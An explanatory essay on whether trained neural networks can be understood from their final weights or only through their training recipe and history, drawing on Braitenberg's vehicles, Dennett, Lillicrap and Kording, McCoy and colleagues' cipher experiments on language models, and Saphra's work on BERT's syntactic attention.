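# Can a trained neural network be understood without knowing how it was made?

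## Analysis, synthesis and networks that nobody wired by hand

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It does this through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps. Engineers choose the procedure and can read every number it produces, but they generally cannot tell from the numbers alone how the network gets from input to output.

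Researchers disagree about where to look for an explanation. Some study the finished network and try to work out its mechanism, meaning the parts and interactions that produce a given behaviour. Others think the training procedure is what people can hope to understand, or that nobody can interpret the parts correctly without knowing how they formed.

The older names for these two directions of work are analysis and synthesis. Analysis starts from a finished system and works back to the mechanism that produces its behaviour. Synthesis explains a system by building it, or by deriving it from the process that builds it. Reverse engineering is a kind of analysis in which researchers divide a system into parts, propose what each part does, and test those proposals.

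### What training leaves behind

A network consists of many small units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the unit's activation. After training, weights normally stay fixed, while activations change with every input. Large language models have billions of weights.

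Training starts from random weights, and nobody assigns a job to any unit along the way. A formula called the loss, or objective, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this thousands or millions of times on fresh batches of examples, and engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

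A feature is a property of the input that a trained network represents in its internal activity, such as a curved edge in an image or the fact that a sentence is in French. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. An intervention is a change to the network's internal activity during a run, made to see what effect it has. The simplest intervention sets one unit's activity to zero. An interchange intervention replaces some of the activity with activity from a run on a different input.

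### Braitenberg's vehicles

The argument over analysis and synthesis predates today's networks, and much of its vocabulary goes back to the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. His book *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984) describes a series of imaginary carts. One of the earliest has two light sensors at the front and two motors, each driving a wheel. Each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, which runs faster when the sensor receives more light. A lamp on the left therefore makes the left wheel turn faster, and the cart turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires are crossed, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches.

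Braitenberg called the first cart a coward and the second aggressive, according to course notes from the University of Sussex. He then reversed the sign of the connections, so that light slows a motor down. With uncrossed wires, the cart turns to face the lamp and stops there, which he called love. With crossed wires, it stops facing away, ready to drive off towards another source. The psychological words were partly a joke and partly a warning. Anyone watching would use them, even though "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put there ourselves," in a line quoted in Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007).

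Braitenberg drew his "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" from such carts. It is easy to invent a machine and watch what it does, even when its behaviour goes beyond anything the inventor planned, but hard to guess the machine from its behaviour. He argued that many different mechanisms produce identical behaviour, so it is impossible even in theory to determine the hidden one "without opening the box". He also thought that inferring a mechanism from behaviour (induction) requires a search, while deducing behaviour from a mechanism is straightforward. As a psychological consequence, he added, people tend to overestimate the complexity of a mechanism they analyse.

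Students check that last claim in the Swarthmore exercise. Three simulated robots run the same light-seeking program, which includes a routine for backing away when stuck, and two of them carry bulbs on their backs. The students show the scene to three people and note whether these observers describe the robots as liking or wanting things, or assume their controls are more complex than they are.

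The downhill half of the law needs a qualification. Cattell (2001), in a student commentary, objects that someone who builds the machinery is unlikely to know exactly what it will do. The Sussex notes support this objection with an example. Some carts have motors that speed up with more light only to a point and then slow again, and the only way to learn what these carts do is to run them. The inventor can easily run the machine and watch it, but predicting its behaviour can be hard even with the design in hand.

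Many different mechanisms can produce exactly the same behaviour. The aggressive cart and the loving cart both turn towards a lamp through different wiring, but an observer could tell them apart because the aggressive one accelerates and the loving one stops. Adding two units between the sensors and the motors makes it possible to build carts with different wiring that behave identically. Let *s*_L and *s*_R be the readings of the left and right sensors, and *m*_L and *m*_R the speeds of the left and right motors. In cart A, the middle units pass on *s*_L and *s*_R unchanged and the wires cross behind them, so *m*_L = *s*_R and *m*_R = *s*_L. In cart B, one middle unit computes the total brightness, *a* = *s*_L + *s*_R, and the other computes the difference, *b* = *s*_L − *s*_R. The motors then receive *m*_L = (*a* − *b*)/2 and *m*_R = (*a* + *b*)/2, which again equal *s*_R and *s*_L. The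 carts drive identically under every arrangement of lamps, so an observer could not tell which was which. Infinitely many other carts would also behave this way, because the middle units can compute any mixture of the two readings that the second set of wires can undo.

### Opening the box

Braitenberg's point about many mechanisms concerns a closed box. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, made this explicit when he restated the law: deducing what a system can do is much easier when you have put its machinery together yourself than deducing the machinery of a "black box" from what you have seen it do. A neural network is not a black box in that sense. Whoever holds the file of weights can read every connection, record every activation and repeat any run with one number changed. (An outsider who can only send questions to a company's model is still in Braitenberg's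 position.)

With the box open, one intervention can distinguish carts A and B, which no amount of watching could do. We shine a lamp from the left and hold the second middle unit at zero. In cart A, that unit carries the right sensor's reading, so the left motor stops and the cart pivots left. In cart B, it carries the difference between the two sensors' readings, so both motors receive the same signal and the cart drives straight ahead.

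The law still has some bearing on networks, because being able to inspect every part does not remove the need to search for an explanation. According to Brown University's course notes *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, even someone who has the program or the wiring diagram finds it quite hard to explain how it produces the observed behaviour. A list of billions of weights fully describes a network's arithmetic but explains very little to a human reader. The analyst still has to find a shorter description and show that it is correct.

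Braitenberg could take the downhill path because he had chosen every wire. An engineer who trains a network chooses a training procedure, which then determines the wiring, so the engineer starts out knowing roughly as much about the wiring as any other observer. In *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, Miłkowski cites the philosopher Fred Dretske's maxim that if you can't make a thing, you don't know how it works, and calls it a negative test only. Being able to make a thing doesn't prove that you understand it, since people train networks every day without knowing how they work.

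Braitenberg's own book includes some vehicles that their inventor did not wire entirely by hand. Shalizi's *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy* describes later chapters in which someone picks up vehicles and copies them sloppily, while those that destroy themselves or leave the laboratory are no longer available to copy. Other vehicles contain a special wire that conducts better the more often the elements at its two ends are active together. In both cases, the inventor supplied a copying process or a learning rule, and the connections followed from it.

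### Reasons for the parts

If nobody chose the wires, it is unclear whether asking what they are for can recover anything. Dennett's account of reverse engineering, in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994), raises this problem most sharply. He defined reverse engineering as the interpretation of an existing artefact through "the design considerations that must have governed its creation". In his example, which Hunt (2001) quotes at length in another student commentary, Raytheon wants to compete with a General Electric device. Its engineers buy several, run them, x-ray them and take them apart. They ask why every part is there, including why certain wires are so heavy, what the extra memory registers are for, and why anyone bothered with what looks like a double layer of insulation. They assume that all such questions have answers, or in Dennett's words that "GE did nothing in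 vain".

Software engineers often use "reverse engineering" in a weaker sense than Dennett does. Miłkowski compares Dennett's definition with one that Chikofsky and Cross published in 1990. In theirs, reverse engineering means identifying a system's components and their relationships, and representing the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. This definition doesn't mention purpose, so an analyst could meet it for a neural network without asking whether a part had a good reason to exist. Miłkowski objects that the definition is so broad that almost any science of complex systems satisfies it. For networks, that breadth is useful because it lets analysts find out what the parts do without assuming that they do it for a reason.

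Dennett had reservations about assuming good design. In a passage that Cattell quotes, he granted that engineers sometimes put pointless things in their designs or forget to remove parts that no longer have a function. The assumption is less safe for natural selection, which sets no goals in advance and guarantees no optimal solution, as passages in another student commentary, by Edvaldsson (2001), show. Human engineers isolate subsystems to avoid unforeseen side effects, and try to give each a single function. Evolution has no foresight and does not isolate subsystems on purpose, so it can keep the rare useful side effect, and one element may end up with several functions. Dennett therefore thought that top-down reverse engineering might never find the right designs for a mind. He was not pessimistic about the method in general, because he regarded biology itself as the reverse engineering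 of natural systems, with thousands of successes. He thought it works there because some functions are carried out by separate organs, such as the kidney and the heart.

Gradient descent falls somewhere between the engineer and natural selection. Unlike evolution, it has a target that somebody set in advance, the loss. But the usual loss scores only the network's outputs, not whether each unit has a single function or whether a person could follow the route from input to output. If an investigator asks, as Raytheon's engineers might, why one particular weight is so large, there are several possible answers. The weight may lower the loss now, or it may have done so only early in training, before other weights made it redundant. It may have started large at random and never changed, or it may have grown as a side effect of a change that helped with one kind of input. Many training recipes penalize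 large weights, which tends to shrink those that serve no purpose, so a network won't necessarily contain such leftovers. An investigator can reasonably hypothesize that a given part has a function and test that. It is much riskier to assume that every part of the network has one, as Raytheon could with a competitor's product.

Dennett listed neural networks among the projects of what he called bottom-up reverse engineering, in which researchers specify many small elements and watch what they do together. The networks were a method of synthesis, meant to help where analysis of the brain had stalled, but forty years after *Vehicles* they need analysis themselves.

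### Three meanings of construction and two questions

"How the network was constructed" can mean three things. The training recipe is the architecture, the objective, the learning rule and the kind of data. The training history is what happened in one run, including the random seed that fixed the starting weights, the order of the examples and every intermediate state. The wiring is the set of final weights and their positions in the network.

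Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, makes a similar distinction for living things, following the biologist Humberto Maturana. An engineer's plan specifies where each component should go. A growing nerve fibre has no map of the brain, so it cannot follow such a plan and has to be guided by "how to get there" instead. A training recipe is like the biological plan because it specifies how the weights change but not where they end up. The comparison is limited because an animal's wiring keeps changing throughout its life, whereas most networks have fixed weights once training stops, which makes a finished network more like Raytheon's purchase in that respect.

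Training the cart with two middle units, instead of wiring it by hand, illustrates the three meanings. The recipe consists of the layout of sensors, units and motors; a loss that compares the motor speeds with those of a light-seeking cart; gradient descent; and lamps in random positions. From the recipe alone, one can deduce that the combined effect of the weights after any fully successful run is to cross the signals. The recipe does not determine whether the middle units will carry the separate readings, as in cart A, or brightness and difference, as in cart B. The most likely result is some untidy mixture, which belongs to the history because it depends on the starting weights and the course of the run. The eight final weights are the wiring, and they determine everything the cart will do.

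How such a system does something is also a different question from why it came to do it that way. Miłkowski remarks that who made a mousetrap is irrelevant to its capacity to catch mice, which concerns how the trap works. But the maker matters a good deal in explaining why it has a spring and not a pit.

Even the "how" question must specify a level of detail. Miłkowski gives the example of two IBM computers, the 709 and the 7090, a version of the 709 with transistors instead of vacuum tubes. They run the same software in the same way, so they share a mechanism at the level of the program, but the mechanisms that explain their speed and how they break down are different. He also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if the same causal process produces those outputs.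 Carts A and B are only weakly equivalent, and an analyst who wants to know how one of them steers is interested in strong equivalence.

Putting the meanings of construction against the two questions gives six pairs.

| | How does the network do it? | Why did it come to do it that way? |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Rules out some mechanisms and usually leaves many | Accounts for what successful runs have in common |
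| Training history | Adds no cause beyond the final weights; may give clues to reading them | Accounts for differences between runs, and for leftovers |
| Wiring | Contains the full answer, in a form few people can use | Does not settle it, since different runs can end in the same weights |

The claim that nobody can understand a network without knowing how it was constructed changes greatly from cell to cell. It is close to a truism when applied to the history and the "why" question, because learning why this run produced cart B and another produced cart A requires looking at the runs. Every analyst accepts the claim when it is applied to the wiring and the "how" question, since the wiring is what analysts study.

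People disagree about whether understanding how a network works requires knowing its history. Two networks with the same architecture and identical weights compute the same thing on every input and respond alike to every intervention, whatever their pasts, so a network's history is not part of its present mechanism. History could still be evidence about that mechanism if watching the parts form helped an investigator tell which of them belong together. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does. The training recipe raises a separate question about how much it limits the networks that could result. For the cart, the recipe determines the overall effect of the weights exactly but leaves the middle units almost entirely undetermined. Nobody can yet work out in comparable detail what the recipe determines for a large network.

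The word "function" causes a good deal of confusion because it can mean either what a unit contributes now or why training produced it. In the General Electric device the two are nearly the same, since the heavy wire carries a large current and an engineer chose it for that purpose. In a network trained by gradient descent they can differ. A unit that exists because it mattered early in training may have no use now, and another may do useful work today that played no part in its origin. Interventions on the finished network measure present contribution. A critic who finds the resulting explanation incomplete may be asking about origins, and further experiments on the finished weights may not satisfy that critic, even if the account of the mechanism is accurate.

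## The view that the training recipe is what we can understand

Much is still unknown about what a training recipe determines, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the recipe is the best place available to look for understanding. They were writing for neuroscientists, who face a similar choice about brains, and advised them to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

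They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Lecturers teach this code to students, and researchers who know it can alter it to solve new problems. But the same people cannot say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

The argument has four steps:

1. People understand a system in a meaningful way only if they have a compact description of it.
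2. The code that trains a network is compact.
3. The finished weights have no compact description, because they hold facts about the world that nobody can summarise.
4. Researchers should therefore concentrate on how networks learn.

Lillicrap and Kording use "compact" to mean short enough to write down in a few pages and pass on to someone else. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules will never lose. Nobody has found anything similar for Go. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without success, because the rules left out of any small set still contain a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably likely Go games at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each, so an insight that eliminates half of them is essentially useless.

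They use balloons as an example of knowledge that nobody can summarise. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, and it seems unlikely that anyone is born knowing them. A network that recognises objects as well as people do must store many such facts. Engineers have shrunk networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people can't understand the shrunken versions either.

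Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description like the one physicists have for gases, where temperature and pressure summarise the motion of many atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for complex abilities. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Lillicrap and Kording expect compact models only where the relevant part of the world is simple, as it is for the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we turn our heads.

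### Short descriptions and useful ones

Compactness may not be what makes the training code understandable. In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) imagine a model with 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of training code. They think people would still understand the code better than the weights, because a programmer can trace a mistake in the code through to its consequences.

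A description can also be short and useless. A program that plays perfect Go by trying every continuation to the end of the game would fit on a page, but it would never finish choosing a move. Lillicrap and Kording exclude such programs by asking for a way to judge a position instantly, so they want a description that is both short and quick to use. The number of possible games is weak evidence about whether such a description exists. In the game of Nim, players take objects from heaps, and with large enough heaps there can be more possible games than in Go. But a player can find a winning move with a single rule, which is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. The long failure of Go books to provide a compact description is better evidence, although it only shows that no one has found one.

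It is also doubtful that people understand the training code. Ierusalem and Senin reply that understanding a network's code does not amount to understanding the network, just as describing the brain in terms of physics would not amount to understanding it. They suggest that someone who really understood networks could be told that the best model for a task has 100 layers and say that 101 would be better. Engineers mostly have to try both. Seven years later, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still describes training methods as the product of trial and error more than of theory. Like the inventors of some Braitenberg carts, engineers know what each line of code does but have to run the code to see the result.

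The balloon example raises a different difficulty, because the recipe is compact only if the data are left out. Lillicrap and Kording accept this, noting that researchers who publish a network point to the source of their data and then describe the architecture, the loss and the learning rule. With all the photographs included, the recipe would usually be much longer than the list of weights. But if a description of training can leave out the photographs, a description of the mechanism can also leave out the facts about balloons. An analyst could explain how a network stores and retrieves facts without listing them, just as one sentence can explain how to find a number in a telephone directory, even though the directory itself cannot be summarised. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether real networks keep facts and procedures separate enough for this to work, since nobody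 designed them that way.

Go doesn't fit the balloon explanation. A program that learns only by playing against itself takes in nothing from outside except the rules of the game, so the code, the rules and the random seed are enough to reproduce its weights. Those weights may be very hard for people to read, but that can't be because they contain a mass of arbitrary facts about the world.

The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay gave a more hopeful reply in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022). She wrote that there may not be a satisfying description for every trained network, but that it seems reasonable to expect some description more compressed than a full list of weights and activity values. The shrunken ImageNet networks already meet this modest expectation, but they don't help a human reader.

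On Lindsay's more useful account, neuroscientists are looking for a simplified set of steps that lets them think through a system and predict the results of new experiments. One example is the idea that successive regions of the visual system "untangle" images, so that different views of the same object end up close together and separate from views of other objects. Researchers can test this idea even though it isn't a working model that can recognise a cat. Lillicrap and Kording agree that such incomplete models may be interesting. They deny only that a compact model could perform the task itself in a domain as complicated as everyday vision. Someone who wants to know how a network reaches its answers may not need a model that can perform the task.

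Lillicrap and Kording also concede that their conclusion may be temporary. Researchers might one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. To meet Lillicrap and Kording's standard, it should let engineers write a powerful image recogniser or Go player directly, with no learning procedure. They also consider that someone might prove this impossible, or that only a superhuman intelligence could ever understand such networks. Their advice is best read as a tentative prediction, made in 2019, about where understanding would come first.

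### Predicting failures from next-word prediction

If the recipe provides understanding, people should be able to use it to predict something about finished networks. The best-known attempt concerns large language models, which engineers train mainly to predict the next word of text from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used that objective to predict where the models would fail. (Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it.) They compare their approach to the finding that Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds each year and have to find them again, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food.

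Their central derivation uses Bayes' rule. A model that continues a text should choose the output with the highest probability given the input, P(output | input). For a fixed input, this means maximising the product

P(input | output) × P(output).

Suppose the input is a message in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Only one decoded message fits, so P(input | output) should be 1 for that message and 0 for all others. How common the message is in ordinary text, P(output), should make no difference. But a trained network only approximates these probabilities. Say it assigns 0.9 to the correct message and 0.01 to a similar but wrong one. If the wrong message is 1,000 times more common in ordinary text, its product P(input | output) × P(output) is about eleven times larger, and the network ranks it higher.

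McCoy and colleagues made three predictions about tasks that have a single right answer. Models should do worse when the answer is an unlikely piece of text. They should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, because they have seen fewer examples. Unlikely inputs should also lower performance, but by less. To test the predictions about text, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length, and made a third by shuffling the words of the second. They checked separately that the models could spell, because letter-by-letter tasks might be unfair to models that process text in larger chunks.

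These results are dated, since they come from the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When decoding messages whose letters had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. A shift of 13 appears online over 100 times more often than a shift of 12, because people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was shifted by 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed with 7/5 and 31. Unlikely inputs had a weaker effect than unlikely outputs, and no significant effect when GPT-3.5 encoded messages.

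These experiments are good evidence that the recipe can guide predictions. The method for undoing a shift of 12 is the same as for 13, so anyone who assumed that the model applied it would have expected equal scores. But the derivation predicts only which case will be harder, not the scores of 51% and 13% or the mechanism that produces them. A network might decode each letter and then drift towards familiar words, or it might guess a whole phrase from a few decoded letters. Either process would favour likely sentences. McCoy and colleagues say they don't claim that the models calculate the two terms in Bayes' rule. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes the work as a computational-level analysis, which concerns the problem a system solves rather than the steps it takes.

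A year later, the same researchers tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that it did much better on rare tasks than earlier models, but still decoded only 47% of messages in the least likely group, compared with 92% in the most likely. On the original tests, it scored about equally on common and rare versions of each task. The gap between the two versions returned when the researchers made the tests harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Even where scores were nearly equal, it sometimes used far more reasoning text for the rare version.

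McCoy and colleagues thought both halves of the result fitted their approach. They attributed the improvement to training for reasoning and the remaining errors to next-word prediction. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since the same two pressures could also have explained a larger or smaller improvement. The researchers also had to infer part of the recipe, because OpenAI had not published the details. They could say only that o1 had probably been trained a lot on next-word prediction.

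More recent work finds similar patterns, although not in the newest models. *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption tests, found that models generally decode structured text better than strings without familiar patterns. It suggests that they may rely more on what text usually looks like than on the rules of the cipher, but this is a guess about mechanism based on behaviour alone. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for automatically generating better task instructions, which helped most with uncommon shifts in tests on models including Llama 3.1 405B. The paper suggests that the new instructions may help models handle letters that wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. The gains were uneven, and GPT-4o got worse at a shift of 10. Still, changing the instructions doesn't change the weights, so some of these models could already handle rare shifts better than their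 first scores suggested. McCoy and colleagues had allowed for this by claiming only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not impossible.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and his 13 co-authors want to predict much more from the recipe, including what happens inside a network during training. They call their proposed theory learning mechanics and model it on physics. In their view, the equations of training are already known and every quantity in them can be measured, so the obstacle is complexity. They point to five kinds of progress: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks, simple laws found by experiment, a better understanding of training settings, and behaviour that many different networks share.

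The cart with two middle units is a deep linear network, because its units only multiply and add. Theorists can solve small networks like this exactly. Under suitable starting conditions, deep linear networks learn the strongest relationships between input and output first. If the cart's two sensors usually brighten and dim together, and its weights start small, it would learn to drive faster in bright light before it learned to steer. Many networks with more complicated units also learn simpler patterns first.

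Training settings can affect the mechanism a network learns, even when the loss falls under every setting. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 middle units learns to imitate a teacher network with three. They vary only a number that multiplies the learner's output. When it is 0.1, the learner's weights grow and line up with the directions that the teacher's units use. When it is 30, the weights hardly move, and many tiny changes add up to the required output. Theorists call the first regime rich and the second lazy. An analyst looking for learned features would have much more to find in the rich regime, and the recipe indicates which regime to expect.

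Some of the laws describe training. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, where the curvature is λ, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. When engineers compute each step from the whole dataset, the steepest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there, yet training doesn't break down. Another law is that the loss of large models falls along a predictable curve as engineers add data, computing power or weights. Nobody can yet reliably calculate the steepness of that curve in advance, and neither law describes what any particular unit does.

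Simon and colleagues don't expect their theory to replace mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and suggest that their theory could help interpretability researchers in two ways. These researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's activity, that it is located in particular components, that it matters for only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training might show when each assumption holds. It might also explain why mechanisms form, such as the wave-like features that appear in networks trained on arithmetic.

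Simon and colleagues acknowledge that a theory written in terms of weights and gradients is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They point out that no one can easily write a formula that separates dogs from cats using pixel values, which is why people invented deep learning. They also expect the theory to take considerable time to reach large language models. Lillicrap and Kording favoured the training recipe because they thought people already understood it, whereas Simon and colleagues think it still needs a science. The newer view seems closer to the truth, because someone can read the training code and still be surprised by what it produces.

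### What the random seed can change

Two training runs can use the same recipe and differ only in their random seed. Any lasting difference between the resulting networks must then be something the recipe does not determine.

Learning mechanics can explain part of what the seed determines for carts A and B, which drive identically but carry different signals in their middle units. If training proceeds in very small steps, the sum of a middle unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays at its starting value. This is one of several conservation laws that Simon and colleagues describe. In cart A, each middle unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight of 1 (the others are zero), so this quantity is 0. In cart B, it is 2 − ½, or 1½. A run that begins with tiny weights starts near 0, so it can't end at cart B, but it could end at a rescaled version in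 which the middle units carry brightness and difference, each divided by √2. The law constrains the size of the weights but doesn't determine which mixture of the two readings each unit carries.

The seed can also change how a cart behaves in situations that training did not cover. Consider a simpler cart without middle units, whose left motor runs at *m*_L = *p s*_L + *q s*_R. To seek light, it should learn *m*_L = *s*_R. But if the engineer places every training lamp straight ahead, both sensors always give the same reading *s*. The motor then runs at (*p* + *q*)*s*, and any weights with *p* + *q* = 1 give a perfect score. Gradient descent changes *p* and *q* by the same amount at every step, because both multiply the same reading. Their difference, *d* = *p* − *q*, therefore keeps its random starting value, and training ends with *p* = (1 + *d*)/2 and *q* = (1 − *d*)/2. The right motor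 also learns two weights that add up to 1, and their difference, *d*′, also keeps its random starting value.

When a lamp is on the left, *s*_L = 1 and *s*_R = 0, so the left motor runs at (1 + *d*)/2 and the right motor at (1 + *d*′)/2. If *d*′ is larger than *d*, the cart turns towards the lamp, and if it is smaller, the cart turns away. Each outcome occurs for about half of all seeds, even though every run follows the same recipe and reaches a loss of zero. A small change to the recipe removes this variation. Adding a penalty on large weights shrinks *d* and *d*′ towards zero in every run, so all the carts drive straight past the lamp. Training with lamps on both sides would also remove the variation, and would teach the cart to steer.

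Large networks may vary less than the cart does. Simon and colleagues review studies in which networks with different random starts, sizes and even architectures developed similar internal representations, and the similarity tended to grow as models became larger and more capable. Image generators with different architectures can also produce almost the same picture from the same random noise. If this holds widely, the recipe determines more than the cart example suggests, and an analysis of one network would apply to others. But how much the networks agree depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and Simon and colleagues list as an open problem the question of how such networks are alike. Networks with broadly similar representations can also behave differently on unusual inputs, where several rules may fit the training data equally well.

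For the cart trained with lamps straight ahead, the starting weights are enough to predict which way it will turn. To predict a large network's behavior from its starting weights, an investigator would generally have to repeat the whole training run or have checkpoints from it. The alternative is to examine the final weights.

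## The view that training history is needed to interpret the parts

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks that researchers who examine only the final weights can easily fool themselves. She calls this habit "interpretability creationism" in a 2023 essay of that name for The Gradient, and compares it to an old explanation of the cuckoo. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the host feeds the cuckoo chick even after losing her own. For centuries, Europeans saw the host as a devout bird showing hospitality to an honoured guest. The host's behaviour fits that story quite well, and people began to see her as a dupe only after Darwin gave them a reason to ask how the behaviour evolved.

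Analysts can tell similarly pleasing stories about a finished network. Suppose a language model represents two words similarly when they are close together in the grammar of a sentence, like "football" and "match" in "My uncle drove me to a football match." An analyst might conclude that the model builds sentences out of phrases. But "football" and "match" also occur together far more often than "uncle" and "football", and this alone could make their representations similar. Saphra finds the grammatical account more credible for some models because they learn short, local patterns first, and learn longer connections more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases.

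She takes from biology several ways a part can exist without doing what it appears to do. A vestigial structure, like the human tailbone, no longer serves its earlier role. A spandrel is a side effect that never had a role of its own, and some biologists believe the human chin is one. Parts can also depend on earlier ones, as a complex eye depends on simple light sensing, or compete with each other, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on sight.

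Saphra accepts that some questions can be answered without training history, such as whether a neuron responds to a particular property or whether the model contains some piece of information. She also accepts that establishing causes takes experiments as well as observations of training. She proposes that researchers repeat their analysis on several training checkpoints and ask whether their interpretation still makes sense.

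### Parts that have outlived their use

The best-known candidates for vestigial structure are selective neurons, which in an image classifier respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Networks perform better when researchers stop these neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons seem necessary for recognising their class, as Saphra explains in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Later experiments suggested that selectivity helps only for a short time early in training. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes selective neurons as a vestigial remnant.

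Analysts can reply that they don't have to guess what a part does, since they can switch it off and see what happens. Saphra answers that switching off a part may harm a finished network for reasons unrelated to the part's supposed job. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra imagines components that the network has stopped relying on, but whose output other components have learned to cancel. Switching off such a component could do harm because the others would still be correcting for its missing output.

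Suppose an old unit adds 5 to a running total inside the network, and a newer unit adds −5 to cancel it. If an analyst switches off only the old unit, the total is wrong by 5 and the network may fail. The old unit then looks essential, even though the network would work just as well with both removed.

The analyst could expose the mistake by switching off both units, without knowing anything about training. But a network with 1,000 units has about half a million pairs to try. Checkpoints could shorten the search, because they would show the newer unit growing in opposition to the old one. Saphra describes this kind of entanglement as a risk but doesn't give an example of a network in which someone has found it.

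### Syntactic attention structure

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues tried the historical approach on BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words in a text, in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). BERT is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Transformers contain components called attention heads, which move information between words. For each word, a head assigns weights to the other words and draws more information from those with higher weights.

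In a model with syntactic attention structure, individual attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations. If the model has to fill in "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may focus on the adjective "ugly" and another on the verb "builds". This specialisation develops during ordinary training, without anyone programming it.

Chen and colleagues measured the structure by treating the word with the highest weight as the head's prediction of a word's grammatical partner. They chose the best head for each type of relation and counted how many predictions were right. They tested the model's grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so choosing at random would score 50%.

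Evidence from finished models was mixed. In 2019, one group of researchers observed the specialised heads, and another found that removing them harmed the model more than removing other heads. But when Chen and colleagues compared 25 BERT models trained with different random seeds, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar or at filling in words.

The researchers learned more from the training runs. In all three of their own runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The syntactic structure appeared abruptly at the start of this fall and then levelled off, and the grammar scores jumped soon afterwards.

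To find out whether the structure caused the improvement in grammar, they added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + *c* Σ γ(*i*, *j*).

The sum covers every pair of grammatically related words *i* and *j*, and γ measures the strongest attention between them in any head. A positive *c* penalises the structure and a negative *c* rewards it. The results below are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. "Language tasks" refers to GLUE, a collection of tests given after some further training on each.

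| Change to the loss | Loss (lower is better) | Language tasks | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Rewarding the structure made it appear earlier, and grammar also improved earlier. Penalising it throughout training prevented both jumps. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but a score of 0.67 is still well above chance. They acknowledge that the model eventually represents some of the same abilities in other ways.

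Another problem is that the penalty discourages all strong attention between grammatically related words, so it may deprive the model of information that any method of handling grammar would need. Chen and colleagues accept that they may have changed something closely associated with the structure rather than exactly the structure itself. In their favour, the jump in grammar always came after the jump in structure, even when they changed when the structure jumped.

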